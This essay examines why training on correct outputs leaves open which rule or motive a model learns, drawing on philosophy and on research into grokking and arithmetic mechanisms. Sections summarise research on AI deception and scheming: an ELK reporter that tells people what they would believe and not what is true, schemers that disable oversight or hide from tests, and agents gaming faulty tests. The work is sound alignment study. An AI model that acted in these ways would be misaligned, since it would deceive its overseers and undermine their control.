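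In a more sceptical commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, the linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt describe an experiment on sentences like "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need". English speakers reject both this sentence and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need", and linguists usually explain both judgements by the same restriction. Training a model on grammatical sentences of the "It is syntax that" type taught it the restriction for that type but made it lose it for the "Syntax is easy" type. This suggests that the model was relying on surface patterns particular to each construction.

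Both experiments are about grammar, which Chomsky already thought a computational system could handle. They don't show how a model produces a remark worth making, so the commentary's larger claim about creative speech needs other evidence.

### Sellars on behaviour that training shapes

How could training produce a mechanism that responds to what is appropriate, if such a mechanism is possible in principle? The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars faced a version of this problem in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). If children learned a language by learning to obey its rules, they would already need a language to understand those rules. Yet it is hardly an accident that their speech comes to fit the rules.

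To solve this, Sellars distinguished three ways in which behaviour can fit a rule. Behaviour merely conforms to a rule if it happens to fit. Someone obeys a rule if they have it in mind and intend to do what it requires. Pattern-governed behaviour lies between these two, and occurs because it belongs to a pattern that evolution has selected or that someone has taught. Sellars's example was the dance of honeybees, in which a bee returning from a source of nectar makes movements that depend on where the nectar is. The bee has no rules in mind, but makes those movements because dances with that pattern helped earlier bees find food.

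In later work, Sellars explained how rules could guide teaching before the learner understands them. A clock ought to chime on the quarter hour. This rule gives people a reason to repair a clock that doesn't chime, but it gives the clock no duties. Similarly, children ought to call red things "red", and at first only the adults act on this rule, by encouraging and correcting the children. Eventually the children understand the rules themselves and can correct other people.

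On Sellars's account, a system trained on correct outputs does more than conform to a pattern, because its outputs fit the pattern as a result of training that favoured it. This explains where the behaviour came from, but not which features it depends on. In a sense, Hans's taps also fitted arithmetic because of his training. Pattern-governed behaviour can therefore depend on a heuristic, as long as the heuristic produced the right pattern during training.

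Training on correct outputs also does not necessarily take a system to the stage at which children can correct others. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) develops this point from Sellars's work. A program that captions pictures may reliably produce "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers, which Schlangen calls norm conformance. A person who says "there is a tiger" can also defend the claim, or withdraw it when a friend points out that the animal has spots and must be a leopard. Schlangen calls this norm participation, and argues that training for accuracy produces only conformance.

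Schlangen argues that the distinction still matters for a highly accurate system, because very few areas have a single correct set of norms and people may still need to correct the system. Gardeners, for example, disagree about what counts as a weed. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables, not fruit, for tax purposes. A system trained to match one set of labels would reproduce the view of whoever labelled the data.

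Chatbots now do much of what Schlangen's captioning program couldn't, such as defending their answers, revising them and arguing about definitions. Developers can train this behaviour by judging outputs too, as long as they judge whole conversations and not just first answers. Schlangen also thinks that speakers take on commitments and have to face the consequences when they are wrong. He argues that a program can't do this, so the organisation that deploys it has to take responsibility for what it produces. That may be right about accountability, but a system that nobody could hold to account might still have reached its answer from the right features.

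### Ginsborg on taking a response to be right

The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg thinks there is a state between trained habit and understanding a rule. Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, discusses her example of a child who has learned to count in twos and says "42" after "40". The child doesn't yet have the concept of adding two, but unlike a parrot trained to make the same sounds, she takes "42" to be what belongs there. If someone challenged her, she might insist that it "came next". Another child, who has no concept of green yet, puts a green spoon in a box of green things with a sense that it belongs there and that a blue spoon wouldn't.

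Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity. She developed the idea in response to Saul Kripke's argument that a person's past use of a word fits many different rules. In her view, "42" is the right thing to say after the earlier numbers, whether or not the child had any particular rule in mind when saying them.

Thornton finds two versions of the idea in Ginsborg's work. In one, the child has no conception of what "42" after "40" has in common with "40" after "38". In the other, she has a limited conception, tied to the case in front of her, which she could express by giving examples or by pointing and saying "it goes like this". Thornton thinks that Ginsborg is committed to the first version and that it fails, but that the second could help explain how children acquire concepts. *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge* is more critical and concludes that primitive normativity doesn't solve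 Kripke's problem.

Even if Ginsborg's answer to Kripke fails, her comparison with the parrot bears on AI training. A teacher who rewards only correct numbers will reward the child and the parrot equally. Training could still favour a sense of what belongs, as it could a grasp of reasons, if that sense improved the outputs. For example, it might help a learner notice a skipped number and go back. In a machine, this sense might be an internal check on whether the next number fits.

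Whether an internal check would satisfy Ginsborg depends on what taking something to be appropriate involves. On Thornton's second version, the check might be enough if it responded to how the series had been going and shaped what the system did next. On the first version, it is hard to say what the child has that the parrot lacks, apart from a feeling of rightness. Outcome-based selection couldn't favour that feeling unless it affected what the child said.

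### Leibo and colleagues on social approval

Sellars and Ginsborg say little about where standards of appropriateness come from. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) traces them to social approval and disapproval, which it calls sanctions. It defines a norm as behaviour that a community of strangers encourages through a conventional pattern of sanctions. Some norms are explicit, like laws, but people follow implicit ones, such as how close to stand in a conversation, without being able to state them exactly.

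In this theory, people meet these standards by completing patterns, much as a language model does. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person as implicitly answering three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. In the paper's example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If the banana is replaced with a plate, she won't eat the plate, even though nobody has ever needed to tell her not to.

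If this is how people behave appropriately, there is no reason in principle why a trained model couldn't. But Leibo and colleagues defend their picture of the mind as a useful model of people and don't claim it describes how people really are. It would be circular to cite it as proof that people and language models work alike.

If the theory is right that sanctions determine what is appropriate, then attending to other people's approval can be a way of responding to the right feature. A guest at a formal dinner abroad who watches the other diners to see when to start eating is doing this, because what they accept makes it the right time to start. Clever Hans's case was different, because von Osten's approval didn't make 7 the sum of 3 and 4. For matters of convention, then, training on people's approval may teach a system what it needs to know, provided that those people represent the community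 in which the system will be used, which a few hundred paid raters may not.

Approval is a worse guide to morality. Leibo and colleagues recognise that some norms are harmful, and Huckleberry Finn lived under one. His community would have sanctioned him for helping Jim, so turning Jim in was appropriate in Leibo and colleagues' sense, and a system that perfectly tracked his neighbours' approval would have done so.

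Norms also depend on context. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place coming from a bank's customer-service assistant. Suppose developers reward a model for jokes that raters enjoyed, and all the examples come from comedy writing. The model might learn to joke only when it is helping a comedian, or it might learn to joke with everyone, and either would have earned the same rewards.

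## Why correct outputs leave the reason open

The model that learns to joke from comedy writing alone is an example of underdetermination, where more than one mechanism fits the evidence or the training signal.

### Rules that earn the same reward

Suppose developers train a model on $n$ cases, each pairing an input $x_i$ with a correct output $y_i$. The reward $r$ depends only on the input and the output. If $m(x)$ is the output that a mechanism $m$ gives for the input $x$, the mechanisms that score perfectly on the training cases form the set

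$$P = \{\, m : m(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n \,\}.$$

Any two members of $P$, $m$ and $m'$, give the same output in every training case, so their total rewards are equal:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, m(x_i)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, m'(x_i)).$$

The reward therefore can't favour one over the other. If training does, the cause is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

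For example, a chatbot that refuses to help trick a relative out of a house could be following a rule to refuse any request that involves harming someone by deceiving them, or a rule to refuse any request containing the word "trick".

| Request | Harmful deception? | Contains "trick"? | Correct response | Deception rule | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a letter to trick an aunt into signing away her house | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
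| Training: an email to trick customers into paying twice | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Training: a letter thanking an aunt for a present | No | No | Help | Help | Help |
| Training: an email reminding customers to pay | No | No | Help | Help | Help |
| New: ideas for a trick-or-treat costume | No | Yes | Help | Help | Refuse |
| New: a letter to make an aunt think a property deed is a birthday card | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse | Help |

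Both rules get all four training cases right, but the word rule gets both new cases wrong. In the training cases, deception and the word "trick" are coextensive features, meaning that they always occur together. A training case removes only the mechanisms that get it wrong, so a thousand more cases like the first four would leave both rules in $P$, while one costume request would remove the word rule.

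Even thorough training can leave many rules in $P$. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every possible input, giving $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ inputs, and each input calls for one of two outputs. Training on 1,000 different inputs leaves only 24 uncovered, but there are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, ways of responding to those 24. Most of these rules are bizarre, and learners don't pick among them at random, so this count overstates the practical problem. But even training on all 1,024 inputs would settle only the outputs and not how the system produces them, because a list of memorised answers and a genuine calculation can agree on every input.

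### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's argument about rules, to which Ginsborg was responding, uses an arithmetical example. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

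In Saul Kripke's example, someone who has only added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, and if she meant quus, she should now say 5. She might reply that she learned to add by counting, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

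Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about her, including any fact about her mind, makes it true that she meant addition. This is a stronger claim than that her past answers are poor evidence. Kripke rejects the obvious reply, that she was always disposed to say 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Her dispositions therefore don't determine what she ought to say.

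Developers can mostly set this deeper doubt aside, because they can run a network trained on sums of small numbers and see what it outputs for 68 + 57. If it outputs 5, they didn't get the addition they wanted, whether the network made a mistake in addition or followed quus correctly. Their only difficulty is that they couldn't have foreseen this from the training sums.

### Selection of and selection for

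In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses one of his son's toys to explain what a selection process favours. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs with holes, the largest at the top. When someone shakes it, each ball falls until it reaches holes that are too small for it, and the smallest balls end up at the bottom. The smallest balls also happen to be green. Sober says that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because their size causes them to fall through.

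Jerry Fodor, who disagreed with Sober about evolution, discussed a version in which a filter with round holes lets through only round marbles, all of them red. He accepted that the filter intuitively sorts for shape, and explained that a round green marble would also have gone through if there had been one.

A program that checks answers works somewhat like the discs. It responds to whether the final answer is correct, so training with it selects for mechanisms that produce correct answers. But unlike a ball, a mechanism in a model depends on some features of its input and not on others. The deception rule and the word rule both pass the check, just as a green ball and a red ball of the same size both fall through the same hole. The design of the checker therefore doesn't show which rule a model has learned.

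### Fodor's frog

Fodor argued that natural selection leaves open a similar question about what animals perceive. He was criticising teleological theories of mental content, which hold that what a mental state represents depends on its biological function, usually understood as what natural selection favoured it for doing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Fodor's example of a frog that feeds by snapping at anything small, dark and moving. Fodor assumed, unrealistically, that all the flies around the frog are small dark moving things and that nothing else is. Snapping at flies would then have been exactly as useful to the frog's ancestors as snapping at small dark moving things. This leaves open whether the signal in the frog's visual system means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog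 and it snaps, it has made a mistake under the first meaning but not under the second.

The standard first reply is Sober's point that selection *for* is causal. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why this doesn't settle the frog's case. The noise is a side effect, but the fly's appearance and its food value both helped cause the frog's success, because the frog got fed by responding to small dark moving things.

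Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He found a related problem in marine bacteria, some of which contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the oxygen-poor sediment where they thrive. The magnets' function could be to indicate north or low oxygen. In 1986 Dretske proposed that an animal represents one definite thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. An animal that can learn to find food by sight, then smell, then sound isn't tied to a fixed list of cues. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes fixed when the animal dies. A similar objection applies to a model whose training has ended. The proposal also seems to rule out definite content for senses that work without learning, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

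Ruth Millikan's answer depends on how the frog uses the signal. Its prey-catching system feeds it only when the signal coincides with food, so in her view the signal means "frog food". Paul Pietroski objected with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or red flowers, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in them means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence and argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it.

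Karen Neander bases her answer on what the frog's visual system can respond to. It responds to size, darkness and movement but not to food value, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. She concludes that the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing". On her view, the frog isn't mistaken when it snaps at the pellet, but a brain-damaged frog is mistaken when it snaps at its own leg.

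Philosophers disagree about how well these replies work. The current Stanford entry says that the leading theories have ample resources to deal with Fodor's problem, while *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the earlier solutions is convincing. The question about AI training doesn't depend on which theory gives the right meaning. Neander identifies the feature that the frog's processing depends on, and Millikan identifies the feature that made this dependence useful. Either way, the frog's processing isn't appropriateness-sensitive, since the frog would snap just as readily at a pellet. Someone applying Millikan's theory might say that the word rule represents deception, because deception is what made refusing correct in training, but a system following the rule would still help with the fake birthday card.

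### How much do causal facts settle?

Fodor later turned his argument against the theory of natural selection. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, argue that the theory needs a distinction between traits that cause success and traits that merely accompany it, but can't explain how selection would make that distinction. In replies to critics for the paperback edition, they point out that natural selection can't look inside an animal or run an experiment. It responds only to correlations between traits and reproductive success, and two traits that always occur together have the same correlation. A scientist, by contrast, can remove one trait and keep the other, and a breeder can say which trait she wanted.

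In the *Boston Review*, Ned Block and Philip Kitcher criticized Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They counted among its main errors the claim that when two traits are linked, there is no fact about which one causes reproductive success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that they had never made this claim and that it would be preposterous. They think there is such a fact and that scientists can discover it, but that Darwin's theory can't account for it.

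Sober's simpler answer is that selection for a trait means that the trait causes reproductive success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that if this is true by definition, selection for a trait can't explain anything. But the trait's effects on earlier generations can explain why it is common now. A cause also doesn't need anyone to identify it. In Sober's toy, nothing has to distinguish size from colour for the small balls to fall through.

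Sober, Block and Kitcher therefore have the stronger argument about evolution, but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's observation about correlations still applies to AI training. When two features always coincide in training, there is normally a fact about which one a trained mechanism depends on, namely what the mechanism would do if one feature appeared without the other. A mechanism that follows the word rule would refuse the costume request, even if nobody ever made that request. But the rewards didn't create that fact, because they would have preserved the deception rule equally well.

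Fodor also raised features that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. One program might recognise triangles by counting sides and another by counting corners. They would agree about every possible triangle, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them, but a programmer could by reading the code. People who only want to know which shapes are triangles have no reason to care which program they use.

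Developers can run experiments that natural selection can't, such as writing the costume request and adding it to the training cases. But they have to think of two features that might not always occur together, and they have to know the right answer when only one is present.

### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines what happens when people don't know the right answer. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor can predict the footage correctly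 in all these cases, so something in its internal state presumably reflects the tampering.

The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be certain of the answer. Two different reporters would score perfectly. One, the direct translator, reports in human terms what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage. In the training cases people believe the truth, so the two always agree. They disagree when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, because the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

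If people also mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces the labeling mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside to show that the problem remains without them.

They then look for a training method that would reliably produce the translator. In each round, a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method would fail. To make the situations precise, they suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might record only what is at each point in space.

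The first proposals try to improve the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the footage according to what she actually did. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could simulate an ideally thorough observer, who checks for every trick that a person could think of. It would score perfectly and still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but building assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than building the predictor. Developers could also search directly for the changes to the person's network that would let her predict the footage best. The breaker answers that the best network might contain no variable for diamonds, so she couldn't use it to label anything.

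Other proposals keep the same data and penalise the simulator for how it works. A preference for simple reporters might rule out the simulator when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. As the predictor grows, the translator becomes more complicated while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the simulator would be simpler. A limit on computation faces a similar difficulty, unless some training cases are hard enough for the simulator.

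A subtler proposal relies on the predictor having to calculate what happens to the diamond before it can calculate what the camera will show. Developers could therefore favour reporters that use only the predictor's early results. The breaker describes a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can then finish sooner than an honest one by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is.

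Developers could also compare answers across many cases and penalise inconsistencies, but a reporter might learn to be consistent only in the ways people check. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could pass by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

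These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any coherent situation in which it fails, because they want one that would work however capable AI systems become. They find it plausible that even the simplest method would work in practice, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They also say their arguments against limiting computation and checking for consistency are far from conclusive. But a reporter's perfect score in training is no evidence that it is the translator. Developers can't fix this as they could fix the word rule, because people can't label the cases that would separate the reporters.

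### The agent that ran past the coin

Correct outputs can also leave open which goal a system has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The training levels were randomly generated, but the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

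Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so the problem didn't show in the agent's training scores. In the new levels, the agent used its skills effectively to get to the wrong place. When the researchers put the coin in a random position in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

This was a small network playing a simple game, and its "goal" was only the place it tended to go. The experiment can't show how often large models learn unintended goals. The remedy was also easy because the researchers already suspected which two features to separate.

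### Motives that fit the same behaviour

More capable systems may understand that they are in training, which adds further possible reasons for their correct outputs. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose a way to list these reasons. Training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, so they predict a system's motives by asking which motives would lead to actions that strengthen those same motives. Their example is a coding agent rewarded for passing tests and for a good score from a reward model, a second AI model that rates its work.

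They identify three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as keeping its influence after deployment. A schemer has a different long-term goal, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns reward because deployment will give it the power to achieve that goal. A kludge is a bundle of narrow drives, perhaps one to pass tests and another to score well with the reward model, which together produce the most rewarded behaviour.

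The ideal versions of all three would behave identically in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), explains that the difference matters after training, when a schemer would often try to take power from people, for example by disabling oversight. A kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently. Researchers who catch a model cheating on a coding test therefore can't tell from the cheating alone how dangerous the model is.

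The motives that developers intend may earn less reward than other motives. If some of the tests are faulty, an agent that wants to write correct code will earn less than an agent that wants to pass the tests. This is worse than underdetermination, where both motives would earn the same reward.

The same penalty can also change an agent in different ways. Suppose an agent wants to do what its developers want, and loses reward because it won't write code that simply returns the answer a faulty test expects. Training might give it a new desire to write such code, or it might leave the agent's desires alone and teach it the false belief that its developers want such code. The agent would behave the same way in either case until its developers convinced it that they didn't want such code.

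Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test for one of these motives, in which developers credibly offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that cares only about reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. But a schemer would have reason to refuse to avoid detection, and a well-behaved system would refuse too. The test can therefore expose a reward-seeker but can't distinguish a competent schemer from a system with good motives. They argue that judging the system's steps as well as its results doesn't solve this either, because a schemer has the same reason to produce good steps as good results.

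In this model, motives are a way of predicting behaviour, and nothing resembling a desire need exist inside the system. The definition of a motive is broad enough to describe any behaviour as the product of some combination of motives. Current AI systems also fall well short of the maximum reward, partly because they never try some of the cheats that would have raised their reward. An early penalty for one kind of cheating may stop a system from trying it again during training, even if a subtler version would have earned more. According to the follow-up, a system's own reflection might also shape its motives more than the rewards do. Researchers can therefore use the model to identify motives that would earn the most reward, but not to estimate how likely a system is to have any of them. That depends partly on other influences, such as what the system learned before reinforcement learning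 and which motives are simplest to represent.

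## What tips training towards heuristics or general methods

Inductive bias can determine which mechanism training produces even when one earns slightly more reward than the others, because that mechanism may be harder to learn and the extra reward may be too small to compensate. The result depends on how simple each mechanism is for the network to implement, how large and varied the training data are, which features the network learns first, and the network's capacity, meaning how much its parameters can store and compute.

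### A cue that is right 99% of the time

Suppose developers train a chatbot to refuse deceptive requests, giving it one point for each correct response. In 9,900 of the 10,000 training requests, the presence or absence of the word "trick" correctly indicates whether the request is deceptive. A chatbot that relies on this heuristic averages 0.99 points per request, and one that correctly identifies deception averages 1.00, so learning the correct rule adds only 0.01 points to the average.

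A patched version of the word rule can close even that gap, by following the word except in 100 memorised cases.

| Mechanism | Training requests | New requests, word right 99% of the time | New requests, word right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Patched word rule | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| Deception rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simplicity can easily outweigh one percentage point. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty $\lambda C$, where $C$ measures how much of the network a mechanism takes up and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The deception rule then beats the word rule only if

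$$\lambda\,(C_{\text{deception}} - C_{\text{word}}) < 0.01.$$

Spotting a word takes very little computation, while spotting deception requires working out what someone will come to believe and whether it is true. A language model may have learned to do much of this from earlier training on text, which would make the deception rule easier to add.

The order of learning matters because learning the word rule removes nearly all the model's errors. After that, only one request in a hundred favours the deception rule over the word rule. If developers adjust the parameters after every 32 requests, about 72% of these batches will contain no such request, since $0.99^{32} \approx 0.72$.

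More data of the same kind wouldn't widen the deception rule's lead over the plain word rule. With a million requests, the gap would still be one percentage point, but the patched word rule would have to store 10,000 exceptions instead of 100. More varied data would hurt both versions of the word rule. If the developers wrote requests in which the word misled half the time, the deception rule's lead over the plain word rule would grow to 50 percentage points.

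Extra capacity could favour either heuristics or general methods. A network that is too small to recognise deception has to rely on a cue like the word. A larger network can recognise deception, but it can also store more exceptions to a heuristic.

All this assumes that the people labelling the requests make no mistakes. If they mislabelled 60 of the 100 exceptions because of the word, the word rule would match 9,960 labels and the deception rule 9,940. Training would then favour the heuristic even without any bias towards simplicity.

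### Small networks that learned to add

Training does sometimes produce general methods instead of heuristics. The best-understood case comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 positions, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

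The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on new pairs, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's parameters and found that it had learned to add by rotating around circles. To add $a$ and $b$, it does the following:

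1. It turns the two numbers into angles, $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
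4. It adds up these scores for several values of $k$ and gives the answer with the highest total.

The main network used five frequencies, $k = 14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency wouldn't separate the answers clearly. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct answer scores 5. Removing these five frequencies from the network's calculations reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

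The change was more gradual than it looked from the test scores. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes, then built the trigonometric method between passes 1,400 and 9,400 while its test score barely moved. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as the network lost the memorised answers. Stopping training when the training score reached 100% would have produced a network that memorised.

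### Why memorising lost

The networks never made the switch when trained on correct outputs alone. They also needed some form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages fitting the data too closely. The developers used weight decay, which continually pushes the parameters towards zero. This penalises some mechanisms more than others, though the penalty isn't based on whether their steps are sound.

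Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built an explanation on this cost. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular method. With weight decay, training minimises

$$\text{error on the training data} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even after every answer is right, training can reduce the error further by making the network more confident, which usually takes larger parameters. An efficient circuit gets the same confidence from smaller ones. Training can therefore lower the total by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

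A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new training case, so it becomes less efficient as the data grow. A general circuit already gets the new cases right, so its efficiency stays the same. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit is more efficient. If the network also takes longer to learn the general circuit, it generalises only after a delay, which is called grokking. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues found that the network generalised without the delay when both circuits developed at the same speed. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

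The theory also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. If a network that has already learned the general method continues training on too few cases, it should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. They also expected a mixture of the two circuits near the critical amount of data, and found a network whose test accuracy rose late in training but only to 83%. These successful predictions are good evidence for the theory, at least in small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images.

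The theory applies to the patched word rule. Suppose the deception rule takes as many extra parameters as 500 stored exceptions. With 10,000 requests, the patched rule has only 100 exceptions to store, so it needs fewer parameters than the deception rule. Beyond 50,000 requests, it has more than 500 exceptions to store, so the deception rule needs fewer.

But the plain word rule doesn't memorise anything, so it stays efficient however many requests there are. Circuit efficiency therefore explains why a general method can beat memorising, but not why it would beat an efficient heuristic that is nearly always right. Modular addition offered no such heuristic. For example, knowing only one of the two numbers leaves all 113 answers equally likely.

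### How language models add

Ordinary addition does offer cues. Two numbers in the thirties add up to something between 60 and 78, and two even numbers have an even sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models rely on many such rules. They looked for the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic in two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia. Neurons are small units in a network whose activity depends on the input.

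In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of its performance. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular digits. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule slightly favours the correct answer and together the rules usually select it.

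To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time, using problems the model normally got right. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. A single heuristic therefore mattered, but others could often make up for its loss.

Pythia did not go through a switch like the one in the small networks during training. Heuristics already explained most of its arithmetic at the earliest stage when it could do arithmetic well, and they developed gradually from there. More capacity didn't remove them either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results to the 8-billion-parameter one. But Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of heuristic themselves, so the neurons they labelled as separate heuristics could be parts of a more regular method.

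Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is such a method. They tested GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Inside them, each number $a$ had a position along a line and positions on several circles:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

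The circle with $T = 10$ gives the last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ shows whether the number is even. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. In GPT-J, middle layers combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$, and later layers turn that helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines them, but they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. They also say this may be one of several methods the models use.

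The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a separate heuristic when viewed alone, but it could be one of several neurons that together represent a position on the circle of last digits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found an arrangement like this in Llama 3.1, where 28 neurons helped compute sums and different clusters of them handled different circles.

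The model used the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal representation of the sum from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", which is good evidence that it was using the sum. The model was less reliable at converting a sum to a month. In 63% of tests on month questions it had answered wrongly, the correct sum was still present in the model.

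Anthropic researchers found another combination of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their 2025 study, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another calculated the answer's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, these results gave 95.

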